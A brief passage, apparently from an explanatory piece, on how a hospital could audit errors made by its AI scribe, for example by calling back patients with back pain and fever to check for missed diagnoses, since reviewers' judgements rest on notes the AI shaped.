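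Counting errors by severity would help, but reviewers would still be judging from notes that the AI had influenced, so the hospital also needs information from outside the notes. For instance, after correcting its AI scribe, it could call every patient who had come in with back pain and a fever and ask whether another doctor had since found the cause.
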